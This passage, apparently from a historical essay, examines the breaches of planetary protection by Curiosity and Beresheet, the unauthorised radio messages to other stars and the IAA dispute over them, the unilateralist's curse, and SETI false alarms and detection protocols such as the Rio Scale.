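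Conley should have known before anyone opened the box, but it is unclear exactly when she found out. She told SPACE.com, in a report carried by Scientific American, that the project had not asked to depart from its plan "until several months ago". According to the Los Angeles Times' *If the Mars rover finds water, it could be H2 ... uh oh!* (2012), she learned shortly before launch, when it was too late to fix. The difference matters because several months' notice might have left time to sterilise the bits again.

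On 1 November, less than four weeks before launch, Conley had the mission reclassified. Curiosity could now touch the surface of Mars only where there was no ice or water, which in practice moved it from Category IVc to IVa. Officials assumed that about 250,000 spores aboard the rover would survive the landing, and that nearly all would die within minutes on the surface.

David Lavery, the NASA executive responsible for the programme, defended the engineers. They had weighed a small chance of finding ice near the surface of Gale Crater, the landing site, against "the specter of not being able to drill any holes at all". Their calculation was reasonable, because Gale Crater lies near the equator, where scientists expected no ice within reach of the drill. Conley agreed that the bits did not need to be sterile there. But NASA's procedures gave her office a say in that judgement, and the engineers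 made it without her.

The team broke the agreed plan, but NASA had changed the mission's category by the time of the launch, and the rover complied with the requirements of the new one. Conley's statements to two news outlets are therefore both accurate, though they can look contradictory. She told the Los Angeles Times that the engineers "shouldn't have done it without telling me" and that it was irresponsible for NASA not to follow its own rules. A few days later, she told Science Friday that the rover had not violated any planetary protection requirement. When the host summed this up as "No foul, no penalty", she agreed.

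The change could restrict the rover's work if it found water. John Rummel, who had held Conley's job before her, joked that NASA would then tell its team, "Now turn around." Conley said she would convene a panel of experts to decide how to proceed. The rover could still study ice from a distance with its laser.

Conley expected the project to write a report on what had gone wrong, so that future teams would ask first. None of these accounts mentions anyone being disciplined. Her office could still restrict where the rover went, even after the box was open, and it used that power to fit the rules to the hardware. It would have been hard to justify stopping a $2.5 billion mission over a drill bit that would probably never touch water, and a project team could reasonably have guessed that.

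### The tardigrades on Beresheet, 2019

Beresheet was a small lunar lander that Israel Aerospace Industries built for SpaceIL, an Israeli non-profit. It left Florida on a SpaceX rocket on 22 February 2019 and crashed on the Moon on 11 April.

Its cargo included the "Lunar Library", an archive about the size of a DVD from the Arch Mission Foundation, an American non-profit that wants to store backups of human culture in space. SpaceIL knew about the archive but did not know that the foundation had added human DNA and thousands of dried tardigrades, hardy animals up to about a millimetre long that live in water and damp moss. Some of the tardigrades were in the resin between the archive's layers, and others were stuck to a small piece of tape.

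The foundation's co-founder, Nova Spivack, revealed this to *Wired* in August. A few weeks before handing over the library, Spivack and another engineer had decided to add the organisms, according to TechSpot's *Failed Israeli lunar lander Beresheet had a secret biological payload*. "We didn't tell them we were putting life in this thing," Spivack said in another interview, explaining that space agencies dislike last-minute changes. The people who knew beforehand were therefore inside the foundation or working with it, and SpaceIL, the lander's manufacturer and the regulators were not told.

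The American government had looked at the mission because the rocket left from American soil. SpaceIL asked the FAA for a payload review in February 2018, and the FAA replied that July. The Space Review's *The curious case of the transgressing tardigrades (part 2)* sets out what the regulations required an applicant to state:

- the payload's name, class, size and weight, and its owner and operator
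- its planned orbits, and the point at which it would leave the launch company's control
- any hazardous or radioactive materials
- what the payload was intended to do during its life

No item on the list directly concerned living things, but the FAA did consider planetary protection. The space lawyer Laura Montgomery obtained its decision, which did not mention tardigrades, through a freedom-of-information request and discussed it in Ground Based Space Matters' *No Tardigrades Here*. SpaceIL had described Beresheet as a Category II mission, and the FAA planned to monitor it before launch to verify "the execution of contamination control measures".

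An applicant also has to report later changes, and the launch company must keep its licence application accurate. The Space Review argues that the FAA needed to be told about the added organisms because they changed the payload's purpose. But SpaceIL, which had filed the request, and SpaceX, which held the licence, did not know the information was wrong and so could not correct it. The Arch Mission Foundation knew, but it was two steps away from the regulator and did not hold a licence that it could lose.

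Under federal law, knowingly and wilfully hiding a material fact from the government is punishable by up to five years in prison. The Space Review raised the possibility of a breach but did not claim to have proved one. No public record shows that the United States or Israel fined or prosecuted anyone over the tardigrades.

The US Federal Communications Commission had recently fined another company, Swarm Technologies, $900,000 for an unauthorised launch. Swarm put four tiny satellites into orbit on an Indian rocket in 2018 after the commission had refused it a licence. Its offence was easier to establish, because it had itself asked for permission and been refused. Even so, The Space Review's *The curious case of the transgressing tardigrades (part 1)* points out that within weeks Swarm raised $25 million in a funding round that depended on having the satellites in orbit.

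### Negligible harm and the duty to disclose

IFLScience's *Thousands of microscopic organisms may have survived Israel's lunar crash landing* reports that Spivack maintained the tardigrades could not reproduce on the Moon. The biology supports this claim, since a dried tardigrade revives only in water, and few survived full exposure to ultraviolet light when the European Space Agency tested them in orbit. Astronauts had left bags of human waste on the Moon decades earlier. COSPAR's Category II requires paperwork but not sterilisation, so regulators might well have approved the tardigrades if Spivack had declared them.

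Montgomery thought the only harm was to the tardigrades. She also doubted that the FAA had the authority to review the matter. Congress had told the agency in 1997 not to regulate what payloads do in space, and she read Article IX of the treaty as binding governments, but not companies until Congress passes a law applying it to them. She added that lawmakers who wanted people to settle on Mars could hardly regard microbes as harmful contamination.

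The Space Review article argues, by contrast, that Article VI made both the United States and Israel answerable for the mission, whoever owned the lander. Locke and colleagues, writing in the same month as Montgomery, could not determine whether the government's power over launches let it impose planetary protection rules on companies. Montgomery therefore identified a real gap, but her objection does not excuse hiding cargo from a review that SpaceIL had already agreed to.

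The Space Review deliberately left contamination out of its criticism, since the tardigrades may have been acceptable under COSPAR's rules. It objected that Spivack had made the decision for the regulators, and quoted a space lawyer's remark that "The butcher does not license himself." Light regulation works only if applicants are honest, and the authors feared that a few dishonest ones would bring heavier rules down on everyone else. In The Space Review's *The curious case of the transgressing tardigrades (part 3)*, they added that other governments might stop trusting the United States to supervise its companies, when some were already asking for binding international rules on the use of space resources.

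The argument about disclosure is stronger because it does not depend on where the lander was going. Spivack was probably right about the Moon, but the FAA would have known just as little if someone had hidden organisms on a private lander bound for Martian ice. The paper called for the government to spell out what applicants must declare and to deter individuals, without imposing costly new rules on the whole industry. A clearer form would help with honest applicants but would do less about a supplier who had decided not to tell. No inspector discovered the tardigrades before launch, and the public learned of them because Spivack talked to a reporter.

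## 1995–2018: Messages sent to the stars without agreement

### The 1995 draft

The 1989 SETI Declaration did not specify how nations should consult before replying to a signal. From 1992 a subcommittee under Michael Michaud worked on this question, and its work became the International Academy of Astronautics' *Draft Declaration of Principles Concerning Sending Communications with Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (1995). The draft covers both replies and unprompted messages, on the view that they raise essentially the same questions.

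They wanted the United Nations' Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space (COPUOS) to discuss whether to send a message and what it should say. Any interested state could take part, and the committee would seek a consensus. The General Assembly would then consider making the decision. Any message would be sent on behalf of all humankind, and the public would see it before it was sent. No state should transmit before these consultations, and states "should not cooperate" with anyone who tried to get around the principles. This last provision could have been effective, because governments ran or funded most of the transmitters that could reach another star.

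Only a member government can put a subject on the committee's agenda. In September 1996 the International Academy of Astronautics sent the draft to all 63 members with its position paper, *A Decision Process for Examining the Possibility of Sending Communications* (1996). The paper predicted that UN bodies would take little notice before a detection. Some governments were interested, but Michaud reported a year later that each apparently wanted another to go first.

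By 2000 the International Academy of Astronautics (IAA) had scaled back its request, asking only that COPUOS mention the position paper in its report and that the UN's space office receive a copy. Jill Tarter presented the paper in Vienna on 8 June, and the committee agreed that the office would keep a copy "on file for review". One delegate took the view, also on record, that the matter deserved serious consideration but did not necessarily need immediate action. Ernst Fasan, who had arranged the presentation, wrote "We succeeded!" in a report for the IAA (2000). He had obtained what the IAA requested, but no state had accepted any of the nine principles.

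### The transmissions

By then the Russian radio astronomer Alexander Zaitsev had sent a message. Two enthusiasts, Yvan Dutil and Stéphane Dumas, had devised a symbolic language that they hoped aliens could learn from scratch. According to Centauri Dreams' *Freelancing an Interstellar Message* (2016), they heard about a 70-metre dish at Evpatoria in Crimea, which Zaitsev used as a radar to study planets and asteroids, and he agreed to oversee the transmission. Zaitsev's *Messaging to Extra-Terrestrial Intelligence* gives the dates and targets of the Evpatoria messages up to 2003.

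| Message | Sender | Date | Target | Consultation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmic Call 1 | Zaitsev's team, Evpatoria | May–June 1999 | Four Sun-like stars | None known outside the project |
| Teen Age Message | Zaitsev's team, Evpatoria | August–September 2001 | Six Sun-like stars | None known outside the project |
| Cosmic Call 2 | Zaitsev's team, Evpatoria | 2003 | Five Sun-like stars | People in three countries wrote the content |
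| A Message from Earth | Users of the social network Bebo, from Evpatoria | 9 October 2008 | The planet Gliese 581c | Online vote on the content |
| Sónar Calling GJ 273b | METI International, the Sónar music festival and a Catalan space institute, from Tromsø, Norway | 16–18 October 2017 | The planet GJ 273b, 12.4 light years away | None before sending; announced a month later |

The Teen Age Message had three parts: a steady tone, music played on a theremin (an electronic instrument with a very pure sound), and digital greetings in Russian and English. The message to GJ 273b contained ten-second pieces of music and a tutorial in mathematics and science. Its senders also planned a longer tutorial for April 2018, according to Wall (2017).

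Hatfield and Trueblood see a trend towards consultation, since half a million Bebo users helped choose the 2008 message. But the users voted only on its content, after others had decided to send it. The organisers of the 2017 project told the public nothing until the signal was a light-month away. Keith Cooper, a science journalist, objected that a group sending a message in secret speaks only for itself.

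### The split in the IAA committee

Support for the draft was weakening inside the SETI group of the International Academy of Astronautics (IAA). *Minutes IAA SETI Permanent Committee* (2004) records that, at a meeting in Vancouver that October, Allen Tough complained that the latest version was too controlling and would stop the public from making their own attempts. Michaud answered that it was only a guideline, with no basis in law.

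Seth Shostak, the SETI Institute astronomer who chaired the group, wrote in the International Academy of Astronautics' *IAA Study Group Status Report* of September 2006 that many members had come to think the demand for consultation before any transmission was "both an unenforceable and undesirable statement". They did not want SETI researchers to have to talk the rest of the world out of something legal. After a straw poll lasting months, those at the October 2005 meeting in Fukuoka voted unanimously to require consultation only for replies.

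The science fiction writer and astronomer Brin gives a very different account in *Shouting At the Cosmos*. He writes that Shostak and several others balked abruptly when a draft seemed ready and allowed almost no discussion. Shostak's report is good evidence that a majority wanted the change, but not of how fairly the group treated the minority, because Shostak was a party to the dispute, as was Brin.

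The group met again in Valencia in October 2006, where it confirmed the narrower rule and voted to organise an international conference on sending messages. The International Academy of Astronautics' *Subcommittees* page for that conference, last updated in 2013, still listed no chair or members.

Michaud and John Billingham, who had led the work on the 1989 text, resigned in protest, and Brin left too. Nautilus' *If ET Calls, Think Twice About Answering* (2017) places the two men's resignations at the Valencia meeting, but Centauri Dreams' *Active SETI and the Public* (2007) dates Michaud's to September 2007. The earlier article is probably right, since it was written that December, only three months after the event.

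The IAA group kept the narrower rule when it revised the Declaration in 2010, and the 2026 version leaves METI out. By September 2010 the group had set up a task force on sending messages, led by Douglas Vakoch, one of the practice's main advocates, who later founded METI International.

### The 2015 statement

The argument reached a larger audience in February 2015, when Tarter, who was neutral, organised a symposium at the American Association for the Advancement of Science in San Jose. Vakoch and Shostak defended sending messages at a press briefing beforehand, where Brin also spoke, according to HeraldNet's *Should Earth try dialing out for E.T?*

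On 13 February a group of critics released a statement: "A worldwide scientific, political and humanitarian discussion must occur before any message is sent." Its signatories included Brin, Michaud, the physicists Paul Davies and James Benford, and Elon Musk. They did not define what would count as such a discussion, and neither had the drafters of 1989.

They also did not say when the discussion would end. Shostak predicted that any symposium on the risks would oppose transmitting, because nobody can rule out danger from beings they know nothing about. Cooper thought this was probably true and suggested a way to end the wait. Over the next century, telescopes could search nearby planets for signs of life, and small probes travelling at a fifth of the speed of light could reach GJ 273b in 62 years. People would then know something about who might be listening when they decided whether to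 transmit.

Many critics did not want permanent silence. Davies signed the statement, and Cooper found Davies's name on METI International's website in 2017. Signing and being listed there are compatible, since a person can want contact and still want a discussion first.

### How far Earth's signals reach

Vakoch's main defence was that it is too late to hide. Vakoch told Nautilus that any civilisation slightly more advanced than ours could pick up *I Love Lucy*, an American television comedy of the 1950s. Shostak estimated in 2010 that an antenna the size of Chicago could detect Earth's stray broadcasts from a few hundred light years away. Brin replied that television and even military radar signals fade below the background noise within a few light years, and said an earlier paper by Shostak had shown this.

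Part of the disagreement is about what a listener would need to detect us. A signal's strength falls with the square of the distance, so a receiver twice as far away needs four times the collecting area. Benford and Billingham objected that an antenna the size of Chicago, about 600 square kilometres, would strain even an advanced civilisation, which would also have to keep it pointed at Earth for an unrealistically long time. Television leakage therefore reveals us only to a civilisation that has built an enormous antenna and is already looking.

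Zaitsev's better example was planetary radar. Astronomers track asteroids by bouncing powerful beams off them, and Centauri Dreams' *SETI's Dilemma* (2007) reports Zaitsev's view that aliens were more likely to notice these beams than old television shows. Critics accept that the beams are strong enough. But each is narrow, brief and aimed at an asteroid, so a distant observer would detect at most an unexplained blip. In *Post-Detection SETI Protocols & METI* (2016), Gertz, a former chair of the SETI Institute's board, suggested banning powerful radar whenever the target passes in front of a star within 1,000 light years.

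Distant observers may also be able to detect life on Earth from its atmosphere, whether or not anyone transmits, but they would not learn from the atmosphere alone that this life has radio telescopes.

The deliberate messages were faint too. In *Costs and Difficulties of Large-Scale 'Messaging', and the Need for International Debate* (2011), Benford and Billingham calculated how far away somebody could read Cosmic Call 1. A dish like the one at Evpatoria could read it from 3 light years away, which is closer than the nearest star. An array with a square kilometre of collecting area could read it from 19 light years, but they put the target stars between 32 and 70 light years away. Because the area needed grows with the square of the distance, the nearest target would need about 3 square kilometres and the farthest about 14. Nobody on Earth has built an array that large, though a much older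 civilisation might have.

The 2017 signal was weaker still, although its transmitter in Tromsø had a peak power of 2 megawatts against Evpatoria's 150 kilowatts. A dish concentrates its beam in proportion to the square of its diameter times the signal's frequency. Evpatoria's dish was 70 metres across and transmitted at about 5 gigahertz, while Tromsø's was 32 metres across and transmitted at 0.93 gigahertz. Evpatoria's beam was therefore about ten times as intense, even with its lower power. Benford argued in *Whispering At The Stars* (2017) that nobody at GJ 273b would detect the new message either.

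These figures weaken both sides' arguments. If Earth is already conspicuous, a message adds little danger but also does little to attract attention, as Brin pointed out. Vakoch could reply that a message shows a wish to talk, which leakage does not. If the messages were too faint to hear, the senders put almost nobody at risk, by the critics' own arithmetic. The critics had a stronger case about precedent, since a later sender with a bigger transmitter could cite five earlier messages sent without anyone's permission.

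### The danger, the cost of silence and the question of consent

Gertz called transmitting "the reckless endangerment of all mankind" and wanted criminal penalties for it. He reasoned that any civilisation we meet will almost certainly be far older than ours. Nobody knows what it would want, but it might have absolute power to harm us. The sender cannot undo the risk, because nothing can overtake a radio signal.

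The point about irreversibility is correct, but the size of the danger is guesswork. Stephen Hawking compared contact with Columbus's arrival in America. A NASA-sponsored study in the early 1990s had warned against relying on such comparisons, since many meetings between human societies benefited both. According to Wright and colleagues, some defenders of METI argue that a risk nobody can estimate shouldn't guide a decision. If so, the benefits shouldn't guide it either, because they depend on the same unknown aliens.

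Zaitsev thought silence had its own drawback, which he called the SETI Paradox. If every civilisation listened and none transmitted, all of them would conclude that they were alone. The paradox applies only to deliberate signals, and astronomers also look for unintended signs of a civilisation, such as waste heat. Nor does it settle who should transmit first, and Carl Sagan thought the newcomers should listen for a long time before transmitting into a universe they did not understand.

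A reply from GJ 273b would take at least 25 years to arrive, and one from the farthest of Zaitsev's targets about 140, so delaying a message by five years for discussion would hardly matter. Shostak's prediction about symposia is a serious objection because an endless delay would forfeit any benefits of contact.

The senders also said no one could have given them permission. Vakoch considered international agreement almost impossible to enforce and consensus about the content unlikely. He was right that no institution had taken on the job of granting permission, since COPUOS had only filed the draft. But no account of these transmissions mentions a sender submitting a plan to the committee, so nobody knows how it would have responded. Shostak, who admired Zaitsev, recalled in an obituary on Centauri Dreams that Zaitsev transmitted "without advance notice".

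The public might have approved of sending messages if asked. In a 2019 survey of 2,000 British adults for Hatfield and Trueblood, 56% said they would vote to make contact and 13% would vote against. But the survey covered only one country, and respondents were considering a case where aliens had already sent us a message, so the results are only a rough guide to what people think about sending one unprompted.

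Enforcement would have been easier than Vakoch suggested, at least at first. Gertz expected the directors and staff of the few big dishes to refuse to take part in a crime. H. Paul Shuch, in *The Politics of Protocols*, asked readers to imagine telling a licensed radio amateur to wait for international consultations, but an amateur's set can't reach the stars. Few people could then transmit as Zaitsev did, but the planetary scientist David Grinspoon warned that as the technology became cheaper there might be such a person "in every neighborhood".

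### The unilateralist's curse

*The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013) describes what goes wrong when many people can each take a step that affects everyone. It assumes that they all want only the common good, but that each person's estimate of whether the step would do good or harm contains some error. If everyone acts on their own judgement, the most optimistic person decides for the whole group, and that person is especially likely to be mistaken.

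Suppose a transmission would in fact be harmful, and each of *n* people independently has a probability *p* of wrongly judging it good. The chance that at least one of them sends it is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With 20 people and a 5% chance of error each, the chance that at least one makes a mistake is 64%. In *Sending and Searching for Interstellar Messages* (2007), Zaitsev named three radars suitable for transmitting: Evpatoria, Arecibo and Goldstone in California. With one decision-maker at each, the chance would be 14%. With 100 transmitters it would be over 99%, which quantifies Grinspoon's warning. The formula applies only if the errors are independent. If all 20 people made the same mistake because they had read the same misleading paper, the chance would stay at 5%.

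*Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) compares the problem to an auction, where the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated the item's value. A sensible bidder allows for this by bidding less. Similarly, someone who finds that no one else has transmitted can ask whether the others know something they don't, and become less confident.

The published version, *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016), includes that remedy among others. Another is for the people concerned to share their evidence and reasoning before anyone acts. They can also agree to defer to the group, for example by accepting a majority vote or an institution's decision, even when they privately disagree.

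These remedies work only on people who might change their minds. At a debate in 2010, Benford realised that Zaitsev didn't particularly care whether anyone received the messages, because he thought sending them was right in principle. Better evidence about the risk might not have moved him. Michaud, who met Zaitsev there, still thought Zaitsev would have been willing to keep talking. The model also leaves out private gain, which gives competing AI developers another reason to act alone.

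Deferring to the group can also block good acts. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* makes this objection and notes that Bostrom and his colleagues concede history does not clearly support their principle. Much of what people now regard as progress began with someone who ignored the majority.

The voting rule greatly changes these odds. Suppose the transmission would be beneficial, and each of the 20 people has a 5% chance of wrongly judging it harmful. If all must agree, the chance that at least one of them blocks it is again 64%. Under majority rule, blocking it would take at least 10 mistaken votes, and the chance of that is about one in 90 million if errors are independent. Approving a harmful message would take at least 11 mistaken votes, a chance of about one in 1.9 billion. But people debating aliens share the same lack of evidence, so their errors are unlikely to be independent,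 and the real protection would be much weaker. The 1995 draft called for consensus among all interested states, which is close to giving each of them a veto.

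## 1997–2026: False alarms, leaks and the rewritten SETI declaration

Several astronomers have had to decide what to do about signals that looked artificial. As far as anyone can tell, none came from another civilisation, so nobody has tested the parts of the SETI Declaration about informing the United Nations, protecting a frequency or withholding a reply. These signals did test the earlier steps, which called on astronomers to check a signal, ask others to check it, and say nothing in public until they knew what it was.

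### The Green Bank alarm, 1997

In late June 1997, a SETI Institute search led by Jill Tarter picked up a set of evenly spaced narrow-band signals with a 140-foot radio telescope at Green Bank, West Virginia. The signals vanished when the team turned the telescope away from the target star and returned when they turned it back. They repeated this for hours. Seth Shostak, who watched the data arrive at the institute's offices in California, recalled in Air & Space's *Aliens on Line 1* that years of searching had produced nothing as promising.

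A second telescope, in Georgia, would normally have checked the signal. But lightning had wrecked its hard drive, and a replacement took about three days to arrive, according to Scientific American's *Contact*. The staff considered asking an observatory in Europe or Australia to follow the star after it set, but decided they were not yet confident enough.

The signals came from SOHO, a spacecraft that watches the Sun from about a million miles from Earth. A radio dish is slightly sensitive in some directions to the side of where it points, and SOHO lay in one of them. Turning the dish away from the star cut off SOHO's signal, just as it would have cut off a real signal from the star. Shostak credits the discovery of the source to a colleague, John Dreher, who had been comparing the frequency with those of known satellites. Tarter remembers her team noticing that the star was setting while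 the source seemed to climb.

The press found out by accident. Ann Druyan, Carl Sagan's widow, telephoned about another matter, and Tarter's assistant told her why Tarter had cancelled a flight home. Druyan told William Broad of the *New York Times*, who rang Shostak about half a day into the alarm. In *SETI and the Media* (2004), Shostak recalled ringing back within six hours to say that the source was probably a satellite. The newspaper ran no story on the false alarm.

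The team had checked the signal before announcing anything, but no second observatory had looked, and the news got out within a day. Shostak later compared the protocols to red lights in Naples, which drivers treat as suggestions. He thought that any competent scientist would check a signal anyway, and that the news would always get out before the checking was done. Shostak (1998) had also complained in *Media Reaction to a SETI Success* that the Declaration took little account of how chaotic a real detection would be.

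That verdict seems a little harsh. The astronomers had claimed nothing, so Shostak could tell a reporter the truth, and the reporter had no announcement to print. A less careful newspaper could have run the story anyway, and Shostak expected the tabloids to do so next time.

### The EQ Pegasi hoax, 1998

The next alarm came from outside the profession in October 1998, when an anonymous hacker broke into a private email list that the SETI League, a society of amateur observers, used for checking signals. The hacker claimed to have picked up a transmission from EQ Pegasi, a nearby pair of stars, with an employer's ten-metre satellite dish after hours, and supposedly stayed anonymous to avoid putting their job at risk.

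The league started checking on 23 October. Space Daily's *SETI Hacked By Prankster* (1998) reports that Nathan Cohen of Boston University looked at the data for only minutes before calling the signal a hoax, and "not even a good one". The hacker went to the BBC, which broke the story a few days later. In *Apparent Hoax Dismays SETI Scientists* (1998), the SETI League announced that none of its 63 active stations could find the signal. In *Anatomy of a SETI Hoax*, Shuch (1999) concluded that the hacker had cut and pasted the images together in the graphics program Paint Shop Pro.

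Shostak felt partly responsible for the hoax. That September, he and Tarter had been observing EQ Pegasi from Arecibo when a signal briefly excited them, and he had published an account of how they recognised it as interference. After the hoax, two Australian telescopes also observed EQ Pegasi. An American writer, Richard Hoagland, misread their results and predicted that an alien spacecraft would hit the Earth north of Phoenix, Arizona, on 7 December.

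The league had endorsed the 1989 Declaration a year before the hoax and, according to SETI League's *What We'll Do When We Hear Something* (1997), had added its own detection rules for amateurs. Its members followed these rules. They tested the claim and told the public they could not confirm it, and the tabloids accused them of joining a cover-up. But the Declaration did not bind the forger or the BBC. Observers could expose the fake because anyone with a suitable dish could check the same stars, and a doctored image could not produce a signal in dozens of independent receivers.

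### HD 164595, 2015–2016

On 15 May 2015 astronomers at RATAN-600, a large radio telescope in southern Russia, recorded a strong signal from the direction of HD 164595, a Sun-like star about 95 light years away. They observed the star 39 times and detected the signal only once. They did not email other SETI researchers until August 2016. Team member Alexander Panov explained in Air & Space's *So You've Heard a Potential Alien Signal* that they had needed a year to estimate the noise level accurately.

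Claudio Maccone, another member of the team, passed the team's slides to a science blogger. The blogger's post, *An Interesting SETI Candidate in Hercules* (Centauri Dreams, 2016), made the signal public on 27 August. The team had planned to discuss it a month later at a meeting of the IAA's SETI committee.

Other astronomers then looked for the signal within days, after fifteen months in which nobody had asked them to. The journalist Nadia Drake (2016) reported that neither the Green Bank Telescope nor the SETI Institute's Allen Telescope Array in California could find anything. *A SETI Signal* (SETI Institute, 2016) gave the institute's upper limit as 0.1 janskys, a unit of radio brightness, compared with the 0.75 that the Russian team had measured.

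The Special Astrophysical Observatory, which runs the telescope, responded to the press reports with an official comment, *Monitoring of the continuum of SETI candidates with RATAN-600* (2016). In it, the observatory's astronomer Yulia Sotnikova wrote that the signal's "most probable" origin was terrestrial. Shostak blamed a Russian military satellite, according to EarthSky's *No alien signal, says SETI astronomer* (2016).

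Shostak also complained, in a statement quoted in Fox News' *'Strong signal' detected from 94 light-years away*, that the team had ignored practice and protocol by not asking others to look. The 2010 version of the Declaration, then in force, called for observations at more than one facility or by more than one organisation. The team should have known this rule, because it planned to present its work to the committee that wrote it.

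The team had some reasons for caution. The signal covered a broad range of frequencies, which made it a weak candidate, and astronomers who report every odd burst soon lose their colleagues' attention. But the delay damaged the evidence. The follow-up observations could rule out a steady transmitter of the claimed strength, but they revealed almost nothing about a single burst fifteen months earlier. If the team had emailed other observatories promptly, a second telescope might have been observing the star within hours.

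### BLC1, 2019–2021

In April 2019 the Parkes radio telescope in Australia observed Proxima Centauri, the nearest star to the Sun, for Breakthrough Listen, a privately funded search. In 2020 a student intern going through the recordings found a narrow-band signal near 982 megahertz. It had lasted several hours and seemed to appear only when the telescope pointed at the star. The team called it BLC1, for Breakthrough Listen Candidate 1.

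*The Guardian* reported the signal that December, while the team was still analysing it. The astronomers published their explanation in two papers in *Nature Astronomy* in October 2021.

Centauri Dreams' *On Astronomical Accidents, and the Proxima Centauri 'Signal' that Wasn't* (2024) describes how the team investigated BLC1. A signal from a satellite orbiting Earth would have drifted in frequency much faster, and distant probes such as Voyager were in the wrong part of the sky. The team also considered a transmitter on an asteroid and a deliberate fake. When they searched the data from April and May 2019 again, they found BLC1 four more times, but they also found the same signal about fifteen times when the telescope was pointing elsewhere. They concluded that human transmissions had mixed in electronic equipment to produce a signal at a new frequency, and that its timing had happened to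 match the telescope's movements.

If a source of interference switches on and off at random, with even chances at each pointing, it will match a fixed pattern of ten pointings about once in 1,000 tries. In a search through millions of narrow-band signals, some should therefore pass the test by coincidence.

The team largely followed the Declaration. It made no premature claim, looked hard for a human cause and published its methods. It could not ask another observatory to watch the signal live, because nobody noticed it until about a year after it was recorded. The leak's one clear harm was that the public knew about an unexplained signal from the nearest star for ten months before the explanation appeared. Michael Garrett, who chairs the IAA's SETI committee, cited the case in Cooper's *How should we handle alien detection in a world of AI* (2026) as a sign of how hard it is for even a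 small group to keep a secret.

### The FAST report, 2022

In June 2022 *Science and Technology Daily*, the newspaper of China's science ministry, reported that astronomers using FAST, a radio telescope in Guizhou province with a 500-metre dish, had found several possible traces of alien technology. Two groups of narrow-band signals had appeared in data from 2019, and another in observations of planets around other stars. Zhang Tongjie, who led the search, said in the same report that the signals were quite likely radio interference and that the team needed to investigate further.

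The story spread quickly on social media and abroad, and the newspaper removed it from its website. Dan Werthimer, an astronomer at Berkeley who worked with the Chinese team, told reporters that the signals were radio pollution from Earth.

Here an official outlet itself publicised the candidate before anyone had confirmed it. Zhang did label the result as uncertain, as scientists should under the Declaration. Deleting the article was probably a worse mistake than publishing it, because readers who found it gone had some reason to suspect a cover-up. The newspaper could easily have added a correction to the same page instead.

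### The Rio Scale

Reporters in all these cases needed some way to tell a weak candidate from a strong one. In 2000 Tarter and the Hungarian astronomer Iván Almár proposed the Rio Scale, which rates a claimed detection from 0 to 10. Norris (2004), in *How to Respond to a SETI Detection*, describes 0 as a hoax or an error and 10 as a certain message from another civilisation. Most candidates should start low, and their scores should change as the checks proceed. In 2018 Duncan Forgan, Jason Wright, Tarter and others published a revised version, Rio 2.0, with this formula:

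*R* = *Q* × *δ*

- *R* is the score.
- *Q* rates, from 0 to 10, how much the discovery would matter if it were real. It depends on such things as how far away the source is and whether people could communicate with it.
- *δ* is the probability, from 0 to 1, that the signal is real and comes from an alien civilisation.

Suppose astronomers detect a narrow-band signal from a star ten light years away that would rate 8 for *Q* if it were real. Before a second telescope has looked, they put *δ* at 1 in 1,000, so the score is 0.008, which rounds to zero. If several observatories find the signal and rule out every known spacecraft, *δ* might rise to 0.5 and the score to 4, but the score approaches 8 only when almost nobody doubts the discovery.

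Nearly every candidate deserves a zero on this scale when it first reaches the newspapers, which is useful for readers to know. But *δ* is a judgement, much like the chance of growth in the formula for contaminating Mars. A single score can also hide how urgently other observatories need to look. A discovery that is certain but of modest importance can score 4, and so can an even chance of a great one, though only the second needs follow-up observations that night.

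### Who should know, and when

Forgan and Alexander Scholz, both then at the University of St Andrews, thought SETI researchers should stop trying to keep candidate signals secret. According to MIT Technology Review's *Too Bad We Didn’t Find Aliens Before the Internet Was Invented*, they wanted a team with a tentative detection to publish the signal and all its data when it submitted a paper for review. They also wanted teams to state, before searching, what would count as a tentative or a confirmed detection, which would make it harder for excited astronomers to lower the standard later. The drawback is that the public would hear about many more signals that came to nothing.

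Ken Wisian, a geophysicist and retired Air Force major general, and John Traphagan, both at the University of Texas, worried more about governments than about reporters. They argued in 2020 that even a trivial piece of alien science might let one country dominate the rest. They estimated that about a dozen observatories could exchange signals with another star. Wisian pointed out on Centauri Dreams that American and allied forces had attacked far more sites than that in Iraq, so a great power might think it could keep its own access and destroy everyone else's.

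Their paper, as Wright and colleagues summarise it, advised observatories to adopt security like that of nuclear power plants or biological weapons laboratories, and scientists to build relations with the police and arrange protection for themselves and their families. In the Centauri Dreams piece, Wisian instead emphasised treaties, and observatories that several countries would run together, with mixed chains of command and data links that no member could cut. These measures fit the problem much better, because a fence around a national telescope may keep out a mob but would not stop the government that owns the telescope from monopolising the signal, and might even help it do so.

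Wright and colleagues, who doubted that a monopoly was possible, pointed out that a big radio telescope is expensive because it can look anywhere and tune to a wide range of frequencies. Once astronomers know a signal's location and frequency, a dish with one motor and one narrow receiver may be enough. They estimated that such a dish would cost between tens of thousands and millions of dollars, and noted that engineers could convert many existing satellite dishes.

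The slowness of communication would also make a monopoly harder to keep. An exchange takes at least eight years with even the nearest star, and at least four centuries with most of the stars that astronomers search, which are 200 or more light years away. Rivals could build their own telescopes in far less time than that. Wright and colleagues also thought that a government might prefer the prestige of announcing the discovery to the doubtful benefits of hiding it.

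Wright and colleagues wanted scientists to share data and educate officials in advance, so that governments would not fight over an imagined monopoly. They thought heavy security might itself cause the conflict that Wisian and Traphagan feared. Governments could take guards around a telescope as a sign that it held something worth taking.

The 1997 alarm is weak evidence of how governments would respond to a signal. Shostak noted that nobody from the Pentagon or the White House called during the night, and that the first outside call came from a newspaper. But the signal lasted only a day and nobody had confirmed it, so officials had little reason to act even if they knew about it.

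Verification provides a better argument for openness. Other astronomers need a signal's position and frequency to confirm it, and a rival could use the same information to observe it. A government could keep a monopoly on the signal only if it trusted its own instruments enough to skip outside checks. That is unlikely for a puzzling blip, but less so for a strong, repeating signal that several telescopes in one country can detect.

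Cooper and Hanks report that some researchers suggest withholding only a confirmed signal's coordinates, so that nobody can send an unauthorised reply. The current Declaration instead calls for discoverers to publish the data.

### The 1989, 2010 and 2026 texts

The IAA's SETI group adopted the second version of the Declaration in Prague in September 2010, and the IAA adopted the third in June 2026.

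| Subject | 1989 | 2010 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | What to do after a detection | How to conduct the whole search, mainly by radio | All technosignatures, but not METI or unidentified objects in the atmosphere |
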